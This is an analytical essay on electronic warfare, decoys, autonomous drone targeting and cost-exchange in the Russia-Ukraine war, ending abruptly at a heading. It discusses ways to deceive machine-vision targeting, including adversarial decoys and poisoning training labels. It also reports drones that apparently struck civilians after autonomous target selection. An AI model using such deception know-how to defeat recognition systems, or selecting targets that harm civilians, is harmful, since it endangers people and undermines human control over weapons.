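The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a much nearer transmitter can overpower them. Jamming leaves the receiver with no position. Spoofing replaces the real signals with imitations whose timings are false but consistent with one another, so the receiver calculates a wrong position. A timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance by 300 metres.

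The autopilot then steers the weapon off course. If a Shahed is on its route but its receiver gives a position two kilometres too far east, the autopilot turns west and the drone ends up two kilometres west of its route.

Guided weapons also carry inertial sensors, which track movement without an outside signal but accumulate errors. A constant error a in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½at² after t seconds. If a is 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. A bomb that glides for a minute might still hit a building without satellite signals, but a Shahed that flies for hours needs some way to correct its position.

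### How much accuracy weapons lost

The best-known figure concerns Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a congressional committee in March 2024 that the shell had hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time after six weeks. Two months later, The Washington Post cited confidential Ukrainian assessments in reporting that the rate had fallen below 10% during 2023 and that Ukraine had stopped using the shell. The two accounts may rest on the same Ukrainian records, and neither separates jamming from spoofing.

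A fall in the hit rate from 70% to 6% multiplies the cost of each hit by almost 12, from $143,000 to $1.7 million at a round price of $100,000 per shell. To achieve the same with decoys, the defender would need nearly eleven for every real target, and the attacker would have to mistake all of them for real. A jammer also protects everything within its range, but transmitting reveals its position.

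The Post also reported that satellite-guided JDAM bombs began to miss by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The size of the miss matters as much as the hit rate, because a large bomb that lands 20 metres from a lorry can still wreck it.

Figures for diverted Shaheds are harder to interpret. On the night of 25–26 November 2024, Ukraine's air force counted 188 drones. It shot down 76 and lost track of about half, probably because of electronic warfare. A few others flew on towards Belarus. But many of the 188 were probably decoys, and a decoy that ran out of fuel could also have been counted as lost. The similar Ukrainian estimate from early 2026, nearly half of the Gerans, applied only to some nights.

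### Ways around the jamming

One way to counter jamming is to use an array of several small antennas and combine their signals so that those from the jammer's direction cancel out. An array with n elements can cancel at most n − 1 separate sources, so a defender facing a larger array needs more transmitters in more places. Russia's Kometa antennas have grown from four elements to as many as sixteen.

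Small attack drones have a different weakness, the radio link to the pilot. A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone can replace this link and can't be jammed. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia turned to fibre-optic drones in 2024 partly because it didn't want to wait for machine vision to mature. The cable's weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry. The cable also gives the pilot a clear picture, without the interference that helps medium-fidelity decoys pass as real.

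NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026) describes Susanin, a system that long-range drones can use to navigate by comparing the camera's view with pictures of the route loaded before launch. Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, says that ordinary Google images are good enough for basic orientation and that electronic warfare doesn't affect a drone flying this way. Russia had already put similar systems on the smaller Molniya, V2U and Lancet drones.

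Susanin supplements satellite navigation. The upgraded Geran-4 also carries an American-made magnetic sensor that reduces the drift of its gyroscopes, according to Militarnyi's *Geran-4 Gets Russian Engine and New Navigation System* (2026). To push such a drone off course, a defender has to defeat several systems that can cross-check one another.

Terrain matching depends on the ground looking as it did in the stored pictures. Snow can disrupt it, and at night little may be visible except lights. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, reports that an adviser to Ukraine's president warned that mass night attacks by camera-guided drones might force the country to reconsider blackouts, starting with roads and highways. If drones come to rely on lit roads, fake lit roads might mislead them much as the strings of lamps at Q sites misled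 German crews, but a convincing copy of a road network would be far larger than a Q site.

The last countermeasure is terminal guidance, in which the drone's own software steers it to the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres. If the software locks onto the target from a kilometre away, the drone no longer needs the pilot's signal by the time it comes within range of the jammer. Jamming nearer the front can still cut the link before the pilot has found a target, so one Ukrainian module, the VGI-9, also has a mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area.

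### From jamming to autonomy

Jamming clearly helped to push both armies towards drones that rely less on outside signals. The most direct evidence comes from the hardware of the Russian V2U. Ukrainian military intelligence examined one in June 2025 and found only one satellite-navigation module, according to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, on the news site LIGA.net. The agency thought Russia had probably given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. Early V2Us still had a mobile-phone modem that let a pilot take control. Those recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

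On the Ukrainian side, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes software guidance spreading to small quadcopters in 2025 and to drones with a range of about 150 miles in 2026, largely to counter jamming. Other reasons were that Ukraine is short of soldiers and small drones are difficult to fly. CSIS also found that officials' central goal was to take people out of direct combat.

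Each step has changed what a deceiver can attack. False satellite signals and radio jamming are useless against a drone that uses neither satellites nor radio, but a deceiver can still use ordinary decoys to attack its camera image.

### Holding a lock and choosing a target

A decoy has to fool the pilot if the drone's software only follows a target the pilot chose, but it has to fool the software if the software chooses the target itself.

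| System | Who chooses the target | Reported range of the lock | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fourth Law module (Ukraine) | Pilot | – | $50–100 |
| VGI-9 module (Ukraine) | Pilot | – | – |
| ZIR module (Ukraine) | Software finds it, a person decides on the attack | 1 km | – |
| Molniya drone (Russia) | Pilot | – | About $300 at first |
| V2U drone (Russia) | Probably the software | – | – |
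| Geran-4 "Seeker" (Russia) | Accounts differ | 5–10 km, depending on the target | – |

With The Fourth Law's module, the pilot places the target in a zoomed window and flips a switch, and the software flies the drone into the target. The VGI-9 works similarly and can follow a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. ZIR's software, which the company trained on openly available pictures, also recognises soldiers, lorries, tanks, artillery and air defences, and can continue without a link for up to three kilometres. CSIS puts the average recognition distance at one kilometre in combat and two in good conditions, up from 300 metres for earlier systems.

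The Molniya's simpler software follows a high-contrast moving object without identifying it, so it can't reject a dummy that the pilot has selected. Such software may also lose a real target, as a Lancet apparently did in a video from January 2024. The Institute for the Study of War describes the Lancet locking onto an armoured vehicle, then veering off at the last moment into a pile of debris that nobody had put there as a decoy. An object placed near a vehicle on purpose could conceivably draw a lock away too, but one video is too little to judge how often that would happen.

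Terminal guidance reduces what a dummy costs the attacker even when the pilot is completely fooled. CSIS reports that guided drones hit 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time. A pilot who keeps attacking a dummy until it is hit will use 6.7 drones on average, worth about $3,300. If a $100 guidance module raised the hit rate to 75%, the pilot would use only 1.3 drones on average, worth $800, and a $1,000 dummy would no longer pay for itself.

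The hit rates come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and companies, some of which sell the modules. The same study reports hit rates of 30–50% for skilled pilots without guidance, so guidance helps them much less. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked only moderately well on front-line drones.

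The V2U is the best candidate for a weapon that chooses its own targets. Its Nvidia computer runs YOLOv5, an object detector from the same family as those used in several laboratory tests of adversarial patterns. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* reports that it searches up to 60 kilometres behind the front for objects that match stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. But Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cautions that outsiders don't know what its makers trained it to attack, so its targeting is hard to judge.

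CSIS thinks that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concludes from more than a dozen interviews that such weapons don't exist yet. One of its interviewees, a drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard, disagrees, saying that both sides have the capability but don't use it widely. The physical evidence supports CSIS's view. An operator can't approve a strike by a drone with no link, and the onboard computer from the July 2026 attack in Zaporizhzhia contained a list of the kinds of target to look for.

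In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. CSIS attributes this decision to the drones' software, but V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so a person could have been involved. If the software did choose the target, ordinary civilian vehicles had the effect of decoys, drawing an attack on civilians.

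It is still unclear whether the Geran-4 finds its own targets or an operator picks them. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* states, without giving a source, that it detects and strikes targets on its own. Kolesnikova (2026), in *Новий «Шахед Сікер» розпізнає цілі за кілометри*, a report for Ukraine's 24 Канал, cites Beskrestnov as saying that in good weather the "Seeker" version can lock on to a locomotive or a single house from five to six kilometres away, and to a ship, a shopping centre or a large warehouse from up to ten. The system can finish the attack after losing contact late in the flight, but that would also fit a drone whose operator had picked the target earlier. Such operator control is quite possible, because Russia now uses radio repeaters to stay in touch with attack drones over Ukraine.

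Those distances are several times longer than the ones for Ukrainian modules, but a warehouse is much bigger than a tank. At its top speed of 500 kilometres an hour, a Geran-4 covers six kilometres in 43 seconds. Jamming in that time would be too late, and so would most attempts to put up something new for the camera to see. (The Geran-4's speed also makes it difficult to intercept.)

### Whether software sees through decoys

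One of the main findings of CSIS's Ukraine study is that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. Writers in China's military, by contrast, treat an enemy's AI as a target for false information, though the evidence for both views is thin.

The CSIS finding seems to conflict with a later passage in the same study. According to that passage, decoys are one of the most pressing challenges for target recognition, and inflatable tanks and false artillery positions confuse both algorithms and operators. The two passages can both be true if software sometimes catches decoys that people miss but is still often wrong.

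Software could plausibly have an advantage in spotting decoys, because it doesn't get tired and can use a thermal camera to check whether a vehicle has been running recently. Ukraine's defence ministry says its system compares an object's geometry, surface texture and heat with those of real equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. The ministry gives no test results. To support the claim, it would have to say how many dummies the software had encountered, how many it had classified as real, and how many real vehicles it had classified as dummies.

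Missing real vehicles may be the bigger problem now. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly missed tanks that human pilots could see, even though the developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. A detector that overlooks many real tanks may also overlook many dummies without being good at telling them apart.

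Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, reports more encouraging numbers. Its founder, Merlin Hipp, says its model identifies Russian targets with more than 80% certainty. In his demonstration, the percentage appeared above each vehicle on the screen, so it seems to be the software's confidence score. A detector can also give a plywood tank a confidence score of 90%, so only a test that includes plywood tanks would show whether the model's scores are justified.

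The Chinese side of the argument appears in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. The newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has described three ways to attack an enemy's AI:

- Against its data, troops change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, or plant false examples in the material from which the AI learns.
- Against its algorithms, they look for inputs that cause mistakes or send the program on useless searches.
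- Against its computing power, they strike data centres or flood sensors with so much noise that the computers fall behind.

Decoys mostly belong under the first, but large numbers of them could also overload an enemy's computers, as Maurin suggests.

The main practical example is an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue side used AI-assisted targeting and appeared to have wiped out Red's artillery, but many of the targets were decoy guns and imitations of units' signals. Blue revealed its own guns by firing at them, and Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units by the time the organisers stopped the exercise.

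Blue took losses because it gave away its positions, as the Syrian batteries did in 1982, and the price of the wasted shells hardly mattered. The exercise is weaker evidence about AI, because people worked alongside the software and may have been fooled too. It also wasn't a war, and the organisers may have known what result the army wanted. Defense One's account depends on what the army chose to publish.

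Chinese writers consider their own military's AI vulnerable too. They warn commanders against depending on it too much and recommend war games in which officers practise overruling bad advice. One drone regiment has trained its pilots on a mixture of real and false targets. Chinese firms also sell decoys, including an inflatable radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts, but their brochures aren't evidence that these products deceive a classifier.

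The same caution applies to Maurin, whose company, Fog Defence, makes decoys that imitate military units' signals. But he writes that the effect on automated classifiers "is my proposal, not an observed result", so his fake radio call at Pokrovsk isn't evidence of that effect. The admission runs against his commercial interest, which makes the rest of his account more credible.

Both claims are broader than the present evidence supports. Some software probably recognises some dummies better than a tired pilot with a poor picture, but it might mistake an unfamiliar kind of dummy for a real target.

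### Dummy soldiers and painted aircraft

Russian forces seem to take Ukrainian recognition software seriously. They were already laying tyres on their bombers in 2023. An analyst at the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russia used both tyres and different coats of paint after Ukrainian drones attacked its air bases in June 2025. The analyst said this might confuse a drone that compares what it sees with a stored image. More recently, Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes. Paint and tyres are cheap enough to be worth trying even without good evidence that they work.

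In early November 2026, photographs appeared of mannequins in Russian uniforms at false firing positions. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that they stood along roads in occupied territory and imitated the mobile teams that shoot at drones. The location makes sense because Ukrainian drones with software guidance had been attacking Russian supply convoys since the spring.

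The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported that the mannequins were meant to distract drones with machine vision. Miller (2026), in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*, said only that AI could mistake one for a soldier. The outlets also disagree about the source of the pictures. Militarnyi credits the Telegram channel Exilenova+, while DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) attributes them to a pro-war Russian channel. The photographs are reasonable evidence that the dummies exist, but they don't show a drone attacking one, or whether the dummies were meant to fool software or human pilots.

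The dummies could also be useful without drawing any attacks. Ukraine's defence ministry uses software to plan routes that avoid air defences. If planners mistake a row of mannequins for real fire teams, they may send drones by a longer route or avoid that stretch of road. The dummies would then act as a deterrent, like the understaffed watchtower in Lin and Washburn's model, until Ukrainian planners noticed that nobody on that road ever fired.

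A slightly more favourable report describes an older, simpler use of mannequins. In September, Lenta.ru (2026) relayed an officer's claim, from the Russian defence ministry's newspaper, that soldiers entering the town of Kostiantynivka with mannequins in camouflage had helped Russian forces advance. The claim concerned deception in general and did not mention AI.

Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes a more elaborate arrangement from December, in which a dummy launcher stood in plain view near real equipment that was much better hidden. This works if the observer stops looking after finding something, as a drone would if it attacked the first object its software accepted. A reconnaissance program that lists every object in view would keep looking. The Ukrainian operators evidently noticed the trick, at least this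 time.

Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, reports that China is supplying Russia with more and more inflatable models of military equipment to lure Ukrainian drones. Rising orders suggest that Russian commanders think the models help, but they could be basing that on piloted drones, which are far more common than autonomous ones.

### Retraining on captured decoys

Developers can retrain a program that has mistaken a decoy for real equipment. They collect images of the decoy from different heights and angles, label them as fake and continue training the program on these and pictures of the real equipment. Training adjusts the program to detect whatever differences separate the two, such as a seam in the fabric, a missing antenna or a cold engine. The developers then test the new version and install it on every drone.

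The speed of collecting new examples and updating the recognition system is crucial. According to CSIS, the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to record enough examples of a new weapon, and then updates all the stations remotely. Collecting images of a decoy could take longer, because someone first has to work out that a launcher in a field is fake, whereas a new drone can be heard every night.

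In the earlier example of 10 launchers and 30 decoys, the decoys multiply the attacker's cost per kill by 4 until the attacker learns to recognise them, and by only 1.3 afterwards. If the attacker needs one week to retrain and the defender introduces a new design every four weeks, the decoys go unrecognised for one week in four, and the average multiplier is about 2.0, assuming the attacks are spread evenly. With a new design every two weeks, it rises to about 2.7. If the attacker takes three weeks to retrain, a new design every four weeks is enough for 3.3. A decoy's value therefore depends on how quickly the defender can change its design compared with how quickly the attacker can retrain.

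The new design only has to lack the feature that gave the old one away, even if it looks no more realistic. If the software learned to identify dummies by their cold engines, adding a cheap heater might be enough. Developers can make this harder by training the program on many kinds of dummy, so that it relies on several features.

Retraining also depends on correct labels. If Ukrainian crews tend a wrecked dummy so well that Russian analysts record it as a destroyed Patriot, its picture may enter the training data as a real Patriot. The next version of the software would then be more likely to attack similar dummies. Mushtra-E, a Russian product for retraining recognition software, accepts only images from the user's own aircraft, according to CSIS. This keeps out files that an enemy has planted. It doesn't keep out a genuine photograph of a dummy with the wrong label. (Its maker, Kronshtadt,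 was close to bankruptcy by August 2025, so the product is weak evidence that Russian units retrain their software in this way.)

A second difficulty is that removing the radio link makes the V2U harder to jam but also limits what its developers can learn from it. Calibre Defence points out that using the V2U in combat gives them data for training. But a V2U without a modem can't send back what it saw, and an attack version destroys its record when it explodes. If it hits a dummy, the Russian side may not find out. A separate reconnaissance drone can film the result, and a version of the V2U that lands by parachute could bring its images home.

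The defender lacks information too, because the software on a captured drone may be unreadable. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software, and the VGI-9 needs a code before each mission. If the computer is unencrypted, like the one from Zaporizhzhia, engineers may be able to test a hundred cheap decoy designs on its program and build the ones it classifies as targets.

Training a program to reject decoys can also protect real equipment. If the program has learned to classify a launcher with a cold engine and a slightly rounded outline as an inflatable, a crew might disguise a real launcher as a fake by shutting it down and softening its outline with a net. The attacker can lower the program's threshold for classifying a launcher as real, but the program will then accept more decoys.

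## Arms races: who can afford the next countermeasure

A new decoy design, or a software update that recognizes and rejects it, helps one side only until the other responds. Who comes out ahead in the long run depends on what each response costs and how long it takes. Long before attack drones existed, American strategists had the same argument about interceptors and nuclear missiles.

### Nitze's test

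In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against Soviet nuclear missiles. Critics argued that the Soviet Union could respond with extra warheads or with decoys such as balloons, and that both would cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. The United States would then pay for the defence and also face a larger attack.

Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms-control adviser, turned this argument into a test in 1985. A defence had to be effective, able to survive an attack and "cost-effective at the margin". *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) quotes his explanation that a defence must be so cheap to expand that "the other side has no incentive to add additional offensive capability". In 1986 Nitze clarified that the comparison included countermeasures, so keeping the defence effective had to cost less than developing ways to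 beat it and building extra missiles.

Money already spent on radars doesn't count, because the test compares each side's next step. Suppose the attacker adds a missile that costs a and carries one warhead and d decoys of negligible cost. The defender recognises every warhead, mistakes a fraction f of the decoys for warheads, and fires n interceptors costing c at each object that looks like a warhead. The defence passes if

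n × c × (1 + f × d) < a

Suppose an attacker launches a $50 million missile, and the defender fires two $10 million interceptors at each object it takes for a missile (these figures are invented). Without decoys, the defender spends $20 million, which is less than the missile costs. With ten perfect decoys, it spends $220 million, which is more than the missile costs. If only one of the ten decoys fools the sensors, it spends $40 million, which is again less than the missile costs.

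### The estimates of the 1980s

Critics often said that the complete defence would cost a trillion dollars. A Soviet source claimed that a highly efficient set of countermeasures would cost only 1–2% as much, or $10–20 billion on that estimate. Supporters used much lower figures, such as the estimates of $60–100 billion cited in the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) for a system that would protect American missile silos and attack Soviet missiles just after launch.

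These figures are for different systems. The Heritage Foundation thought that someone had invented the trillion-dollar figure and that, if it meant anything, it covered several layers of defence over several decades. The Soviet percentage was an extreme claim from a government that wanted to discourage the programme.

The Heritage Foundation's best argument was that falling computing costs would help the defender more than the attacker. In 1985 a $3,000 personal computer could do roughly what a mainframe costing $15 million in 1985 money had done twenty years earlier, a fall in price of about 35% a year. Telling warheads from decoys takes a lot of computing, whereas missiles had already gained most of the accuracy that electronics could give them. The Heritage Foundation also argued that decoys cost more than they seemed to, since a balloon has to inflate at the right moment, give off heat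 like a warhead and carry small jets to control its position.

Destroying a missile before it released its warheads and decoys would eliminate both. The Soviets could have cut the time available for this from 3–5 minutes to 1–2 with faster-burning rockets, but these would have needed more fuel, carried fewer warheads and taken at least ten years to deploy.

The United States never built the system, so nobody found out which side was right about its costs. The prediction about computing was largely correct, but cheap computers now help attackers too. Similar hardware steers an interceptor drone into a Shahed and lets an attack drone find its target.

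### Costlow's objection

Costlow, a former adviser on missile defence at the Pentagon, thinks that cost should be one consideration among several and shouldn't rule out a defence by itself. He argues that Nitze's test depends on four assumptions about the rival: that it knows what the next step would cost each side, wants to pay for a response, can afford one and doesn't already believe that it can get through. Russian officials, for example, already say that their missiles can defeat American defences, so they may see no need to build more in response.

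He also points out that the United States paid about $13 billion for an aircraft carrier even though a much cheaper weapon could probably sink it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a carrier's main purpose isn't to stop anti-ship missiles. Comparing the price of one more anti-ship missile with the cost of protecting the carrier from it would be closer to Nitze's test.

Costlow is more persuasive about the value of what a defence protects. Nobody would regret intercepting ten North Korean warheads, even if the interceptors cost more than the missiles. But this doesn't answer Nitze's worry that the rival would build more missiles. Costlow suggests that an attacker might hesitate to send more than 200 missiles at the United States, since this could look like the start of a first strike and bring retaliation. Russia evidently doesn't hesitate in this way with drones, since it launches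 thousands at Ukraine every month.

### From interceptor drones to jets

In 2026 Ukraine found a cheap defence against Shaheds, and within months Russia was using a more expensive drone to get past it.

Interceptor drones shot down about 10% of incoming Shaheds over the winter and about half by early June, according to Beskrestnov, the electronic-warfare adviser (Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones* (2026)). After one raid that spring, he told a Ukrainian news agency that only 5% of the Shaheds had got through. *A war of drones* reports that Russian activity then declined noticeably. An interceptor drone costs $2,500 and a Shahed $50,000, so the interceptor easily passes Nitze's test in its 1985 form, and for a while Russia seemed to lose its incentive to send more Shaheds.

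Russia first used the jet-powered Geran-4 in combat in May. It can fly at 400 to 500 kilometres an hour, while even Ukraine's fastest interceptor drones typically reach only 300 to 400. Ukrainian military intelligence called it a direct countermeasure to them. The numbers then rose quickly:

| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones launched | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| June | About 350 | – |
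| July | About 1,500 | – |
| August | Over 2,800 | About 60% |
| 1–26 September | Over 2,730 | About 55% |
| Three months to 27 October | – | Nearly 60% (Geran-4 type) |
| 22–28 November | – | 77% |

The June and July counts come from *A war of drones*. Tu.no's *Russiske jetdrevne droner skaper store problemer for Ukraina* (2026) gives about 450 for June, summarising Ukrainian military data that Reuters obtained. The August figures come from the air force, as reported by Radio Svoboda, and the September figures come from President Zelenskyy (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). The figure of nearly 60% comes from Ukraine's General Staff (24 Канал's *Досягає 80%*, 2026).

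The General Staff's figure is a three-month average, and the air force had already reported about 60% at the start of September, so October brought little recovery. In some attacks, though, Ukraine stopped up to 80% of the jets. The 77% in late November looks like a clearer improvement, but it covers only one week. Meanwhile, Russia was using a larger share of jets. They made up about 15% of its drones in June, according to an industry representative in Rozouvan (2026), *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*, and more than two-thirds in the week to 4 December (Vivdych, 2026, *A missile designed to be cheap and aimed at jet-powered Geran drones*).

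### What the faster drone cost both sides

The jet-powered drones cost several times as much to produce as the older Gerans, according to estimates in Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no antidote to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026). They can still be the better buy for Russia because the relevant measure, as in the CSIS estimate, is the cost per arrival, which is the price of a drone divided by the share that get through.

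If Ukraine stops 90% of ordinary Shaheds, at $50,000 each, Russia spends $500,000 for each one that arrives. If Ukraine stops 55% of the jets, a jet costs less per arrival as long as its price is below $225,000, or 4.5 times that of a Shahed. At the late-November rates of 77% for jets and 91% for other drones, the jet's price has to be below about 2.6 times that of a Shahed. So the jets may have cost less per arrival than ordinary Shaheds in September but more by the end of November. This calculation ignores differences in range, warhead and accuracy. Operators can steer at least some of the jets in flight, which makes a hit on a particular building more likely.

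Ukraine's costs rose too. In October Zelenskyy said fighter aircraft accounted for 55–60% of the jet-powered drones shot down, while the F-16s were reportedly running short of air-to-air missiles (Fornusek, 2026, *Over half of Russian jet-powered drones downed by Ukraine's aircraft, Zelensky says*). Restrictions on Starlink satellite service were also limiting the interceptor drones. If Ukraine fires a $1 million missile at a $200,000 drone, the defence fails the 1986 version of Nitze's test, which includes the cost of answering countermeasures.

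The cost advantage may soon shift again. Ukraine is testing guided missiles that its air force's deputy commander expects to cost much less than the jet-powered drones they are meant to destroy, according to Tu.no. But of the more than 60 Ukrainian companies working on ways to stop these drones, only a handful have shown results. Russia's next drone may also reach 1,000 kilometres an hour, a Ukrainian lawmaker warned in Mukhina (2026), *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*.

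Zelenskyy said in September that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027. He cited Russian documents obtained by Ukrainian intelligence, though he was also asking Ukraine's partners for more help. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia now builds about 3,000 jet-powered drones a month, or 36,000 a year. If the whole budget went on 36,000 of these drones, each would cost about $333,000. Either a large share of the budget is for loitering munitions, or the jet-powered drones are very expensive, or Russia intends to build many more of them than it does now.

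The size of the budget shows why the cost-exchange ratio matters so much to Ukraine. Suppose all $12 billion bought $200,000 jets and Ukraine fired once at each:

| Ukraine's weapon | Russian spending ÷ Ukrainian spending | Cost to Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million missile | 0.2 | $60 billion |
| $100,000 missile | 2 | $6 billion |

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has money to spare. Russia's finance ministry estimated in February that war spending would exceed this year's budget by at least 2 trillion roubles, about $28 billion (Fortune, 2026). Ukraine had a budget deficit of $27 billion in September, much of it for defence (Denisova, 2026, *Zelensky warns Ukraine could face 'serious challenges' with drones this winter*). Russia has so far chosen to overspend rather than give up its drone campaign, though Costlow is right that a rival may be unable to afford a response.

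### Three possible courses

Cheap deception and cheap defences could discourage armies from buying expensive weapons. Some evidence comes from Ukrinform's *Russia cutting missile production, expanding drone output to 7 million FPVs*, in which Zelenskyy describes Russian documents that show fewer missiles and more drones. But he said the reason was that drones are hard to stop in large numbers, and he didn't mention decoys. In September 2025, however, IntelliNews' *Russia plans to double missile production to 2,500 a year* reported that Russia meant to build more of both, and Russia was still launching over 100 ballistic missiles a month in July 2026. The Geran-4 is a clear counterexample, since Russia responded to a cheap defence by buying a more expensive drone.

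There is much better evidence that the contest leads to mass production. Russia planned to build 110,000 long-range drones in 2026, about 40% more than in 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures in Litnarovych (2026), *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily*. The website Defense Express projected that output would rise from 142 a day in January to 455 a day in December. About 45% of the drones would be decoys. Ukraine was making 200 to 300 drones a day in August, and Zelenskyy said it needed more than three times as many to keep up (Fenbert, 2026, *'We need more money'*).

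Decoys are only one cause of this growth, and both countries would want more attack drones even without decoys. Growth in the second half of 2026 was also fastest in jet-powered drones rather than the cheapest models. A deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence said in August that Russia was reorganising its factories to concentrate on the Geran-4 and Geran-5.

Spending could also shift towards sensors and ways of telling weapons from decoys. Ukraine has built a network of radars, microphones, cameras and infrared sensors, and its interceptors use machine vision to steer themselves in the final approach. According to Janes, some interceptors now home in on the heat of a jet's engine. But most of this equipment helps Ukraine find and catch drones, and doesn't necessarily help it identify which ones are armed.

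Under the earlier firing rule, recognising decoys saves the most money when interceptors are expensive. In a raid of 100 drones with 45 decoys, recognising every decoy would save $112,500 if the defender fires one $2,500 interceptor drone at each object, but $45 million if it fires one $1 million missile at each. The jets have therefore made recognising decoys more valuable by forcing Ukraine to use better weapons.

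The jets may also have made the defenders' job easier, because a slow foam Gerbera can't pass for a drone flying at 400 kilometres an hour. A decoy that fast would need a powerful engine, which would make it much more expensive. Slow decoys can still be useful when flown among the slower Shaheds, or to keep gun crews and radar operators busy while the jets fly past.

### What sets the pace

The price of a countermeasure matters less if it stays useful for a long time. One that costs F to develop and gains g a month pays for itself if the enemy takes more than F/g months to respond. A new dummy that costs $20,000 to design and makes the enemy waste $50,000 worth of drones a week would pay for itself within a week. A new sensor that costs $100 million and saves $10 million a month would have to stay useful for ten months to recover its cost.

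This favours the deceiver when the other side has to buy new equipment, but much less when it can update software. The Ukrainian acoustic network mentioned earlier needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, but manufacturers told the Associated Press that building enough new interceptors and training pilots could take up to six months (ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors*, 2026).

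Russia also needed time, about two and a half years, to go from experimental jets to producing 3,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. The jets seemed to arrive suddenly in the summer of 2026 because Russia had done the slow development work earlier. Meduza dates Russia's first jet-powered drone to early 2025, well before Ukraine's interceptors were working at scale.

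Ukraine therefore had some warning. One of its interceptor drones shot down a Geran-4 in early May, before Russia used many of them. *A war of drones* blames Ukraine's military and political leaders for failing to anticipate the change. Ukraine needed production lines and trained crews to stop thousands of jet drones, not just a way to stop one.

Decoy makers could keep several unused designs ready for production, and attackers could test software updates before they need them. But if attackers need a new camera or radar to tell a dummy from a real target, even a simple dummy could remain useful for months.

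Software can sometimes make up for slow hardware. An interceptor has to be faster than a Geran-4 to catch it from behind, but not to hit it head-on. According to Tu.no, Ukrainian crews have made some successful head-on attacks, with both automated guidance and manual control, and developers are working on AI that would make such attacks easier by precisely predicting a drone's path.

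## Escalation: deterrence theory, wargames and incidents

Decoys may also affect whether a war starts or spreads. Most of the theory concerns nuclear weapons. If one government could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike, it might be tempted to try in a crisis, and the rival might fire first out of fear. Strategists call a situation stable when neither side feels pressure to strike first. Stability depends largely on second-strike forces, which can survive an attack and retaliate.

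### Hiding nuclear launchers among decoys

An attacker has to destroy almost all of its enemy's nuclear weapons, because a few survivors could devastate the attacker's cities. This makes decoys more valuable than in a conventional war, where destroying 8 of 10 launchers is a good result. If the attacker recognises each real launcher independently with probability h, its chance of recognising all R of them is h^R. With 20 launchers and h = 0.9, that is about 12%.

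The attacker can lower its threshold for accepting an object as real. With the sensor from the earlier examples (h = 0.9 and f = 0.09), raising h to 0.99 raises f to about 0.38. If the 20 launchers hide among 60 decoys, the attacker would have to fire at about 43 objects instead of 23. It would still have an 18% chance of missing at least one launcher when classifying the objects, and some of its weapons would fail.

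An attacker could also fire at every possible target. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter's administration planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union would need at least 4,600 warheads to be sure of hitting them all. President Ronald Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981. Such a scheme protects the missiles only until the attacker has a warhead for every shelter, so it could encourage the kind of build-up that Nitze worried about.

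### Whether AI helps hiders or searchers

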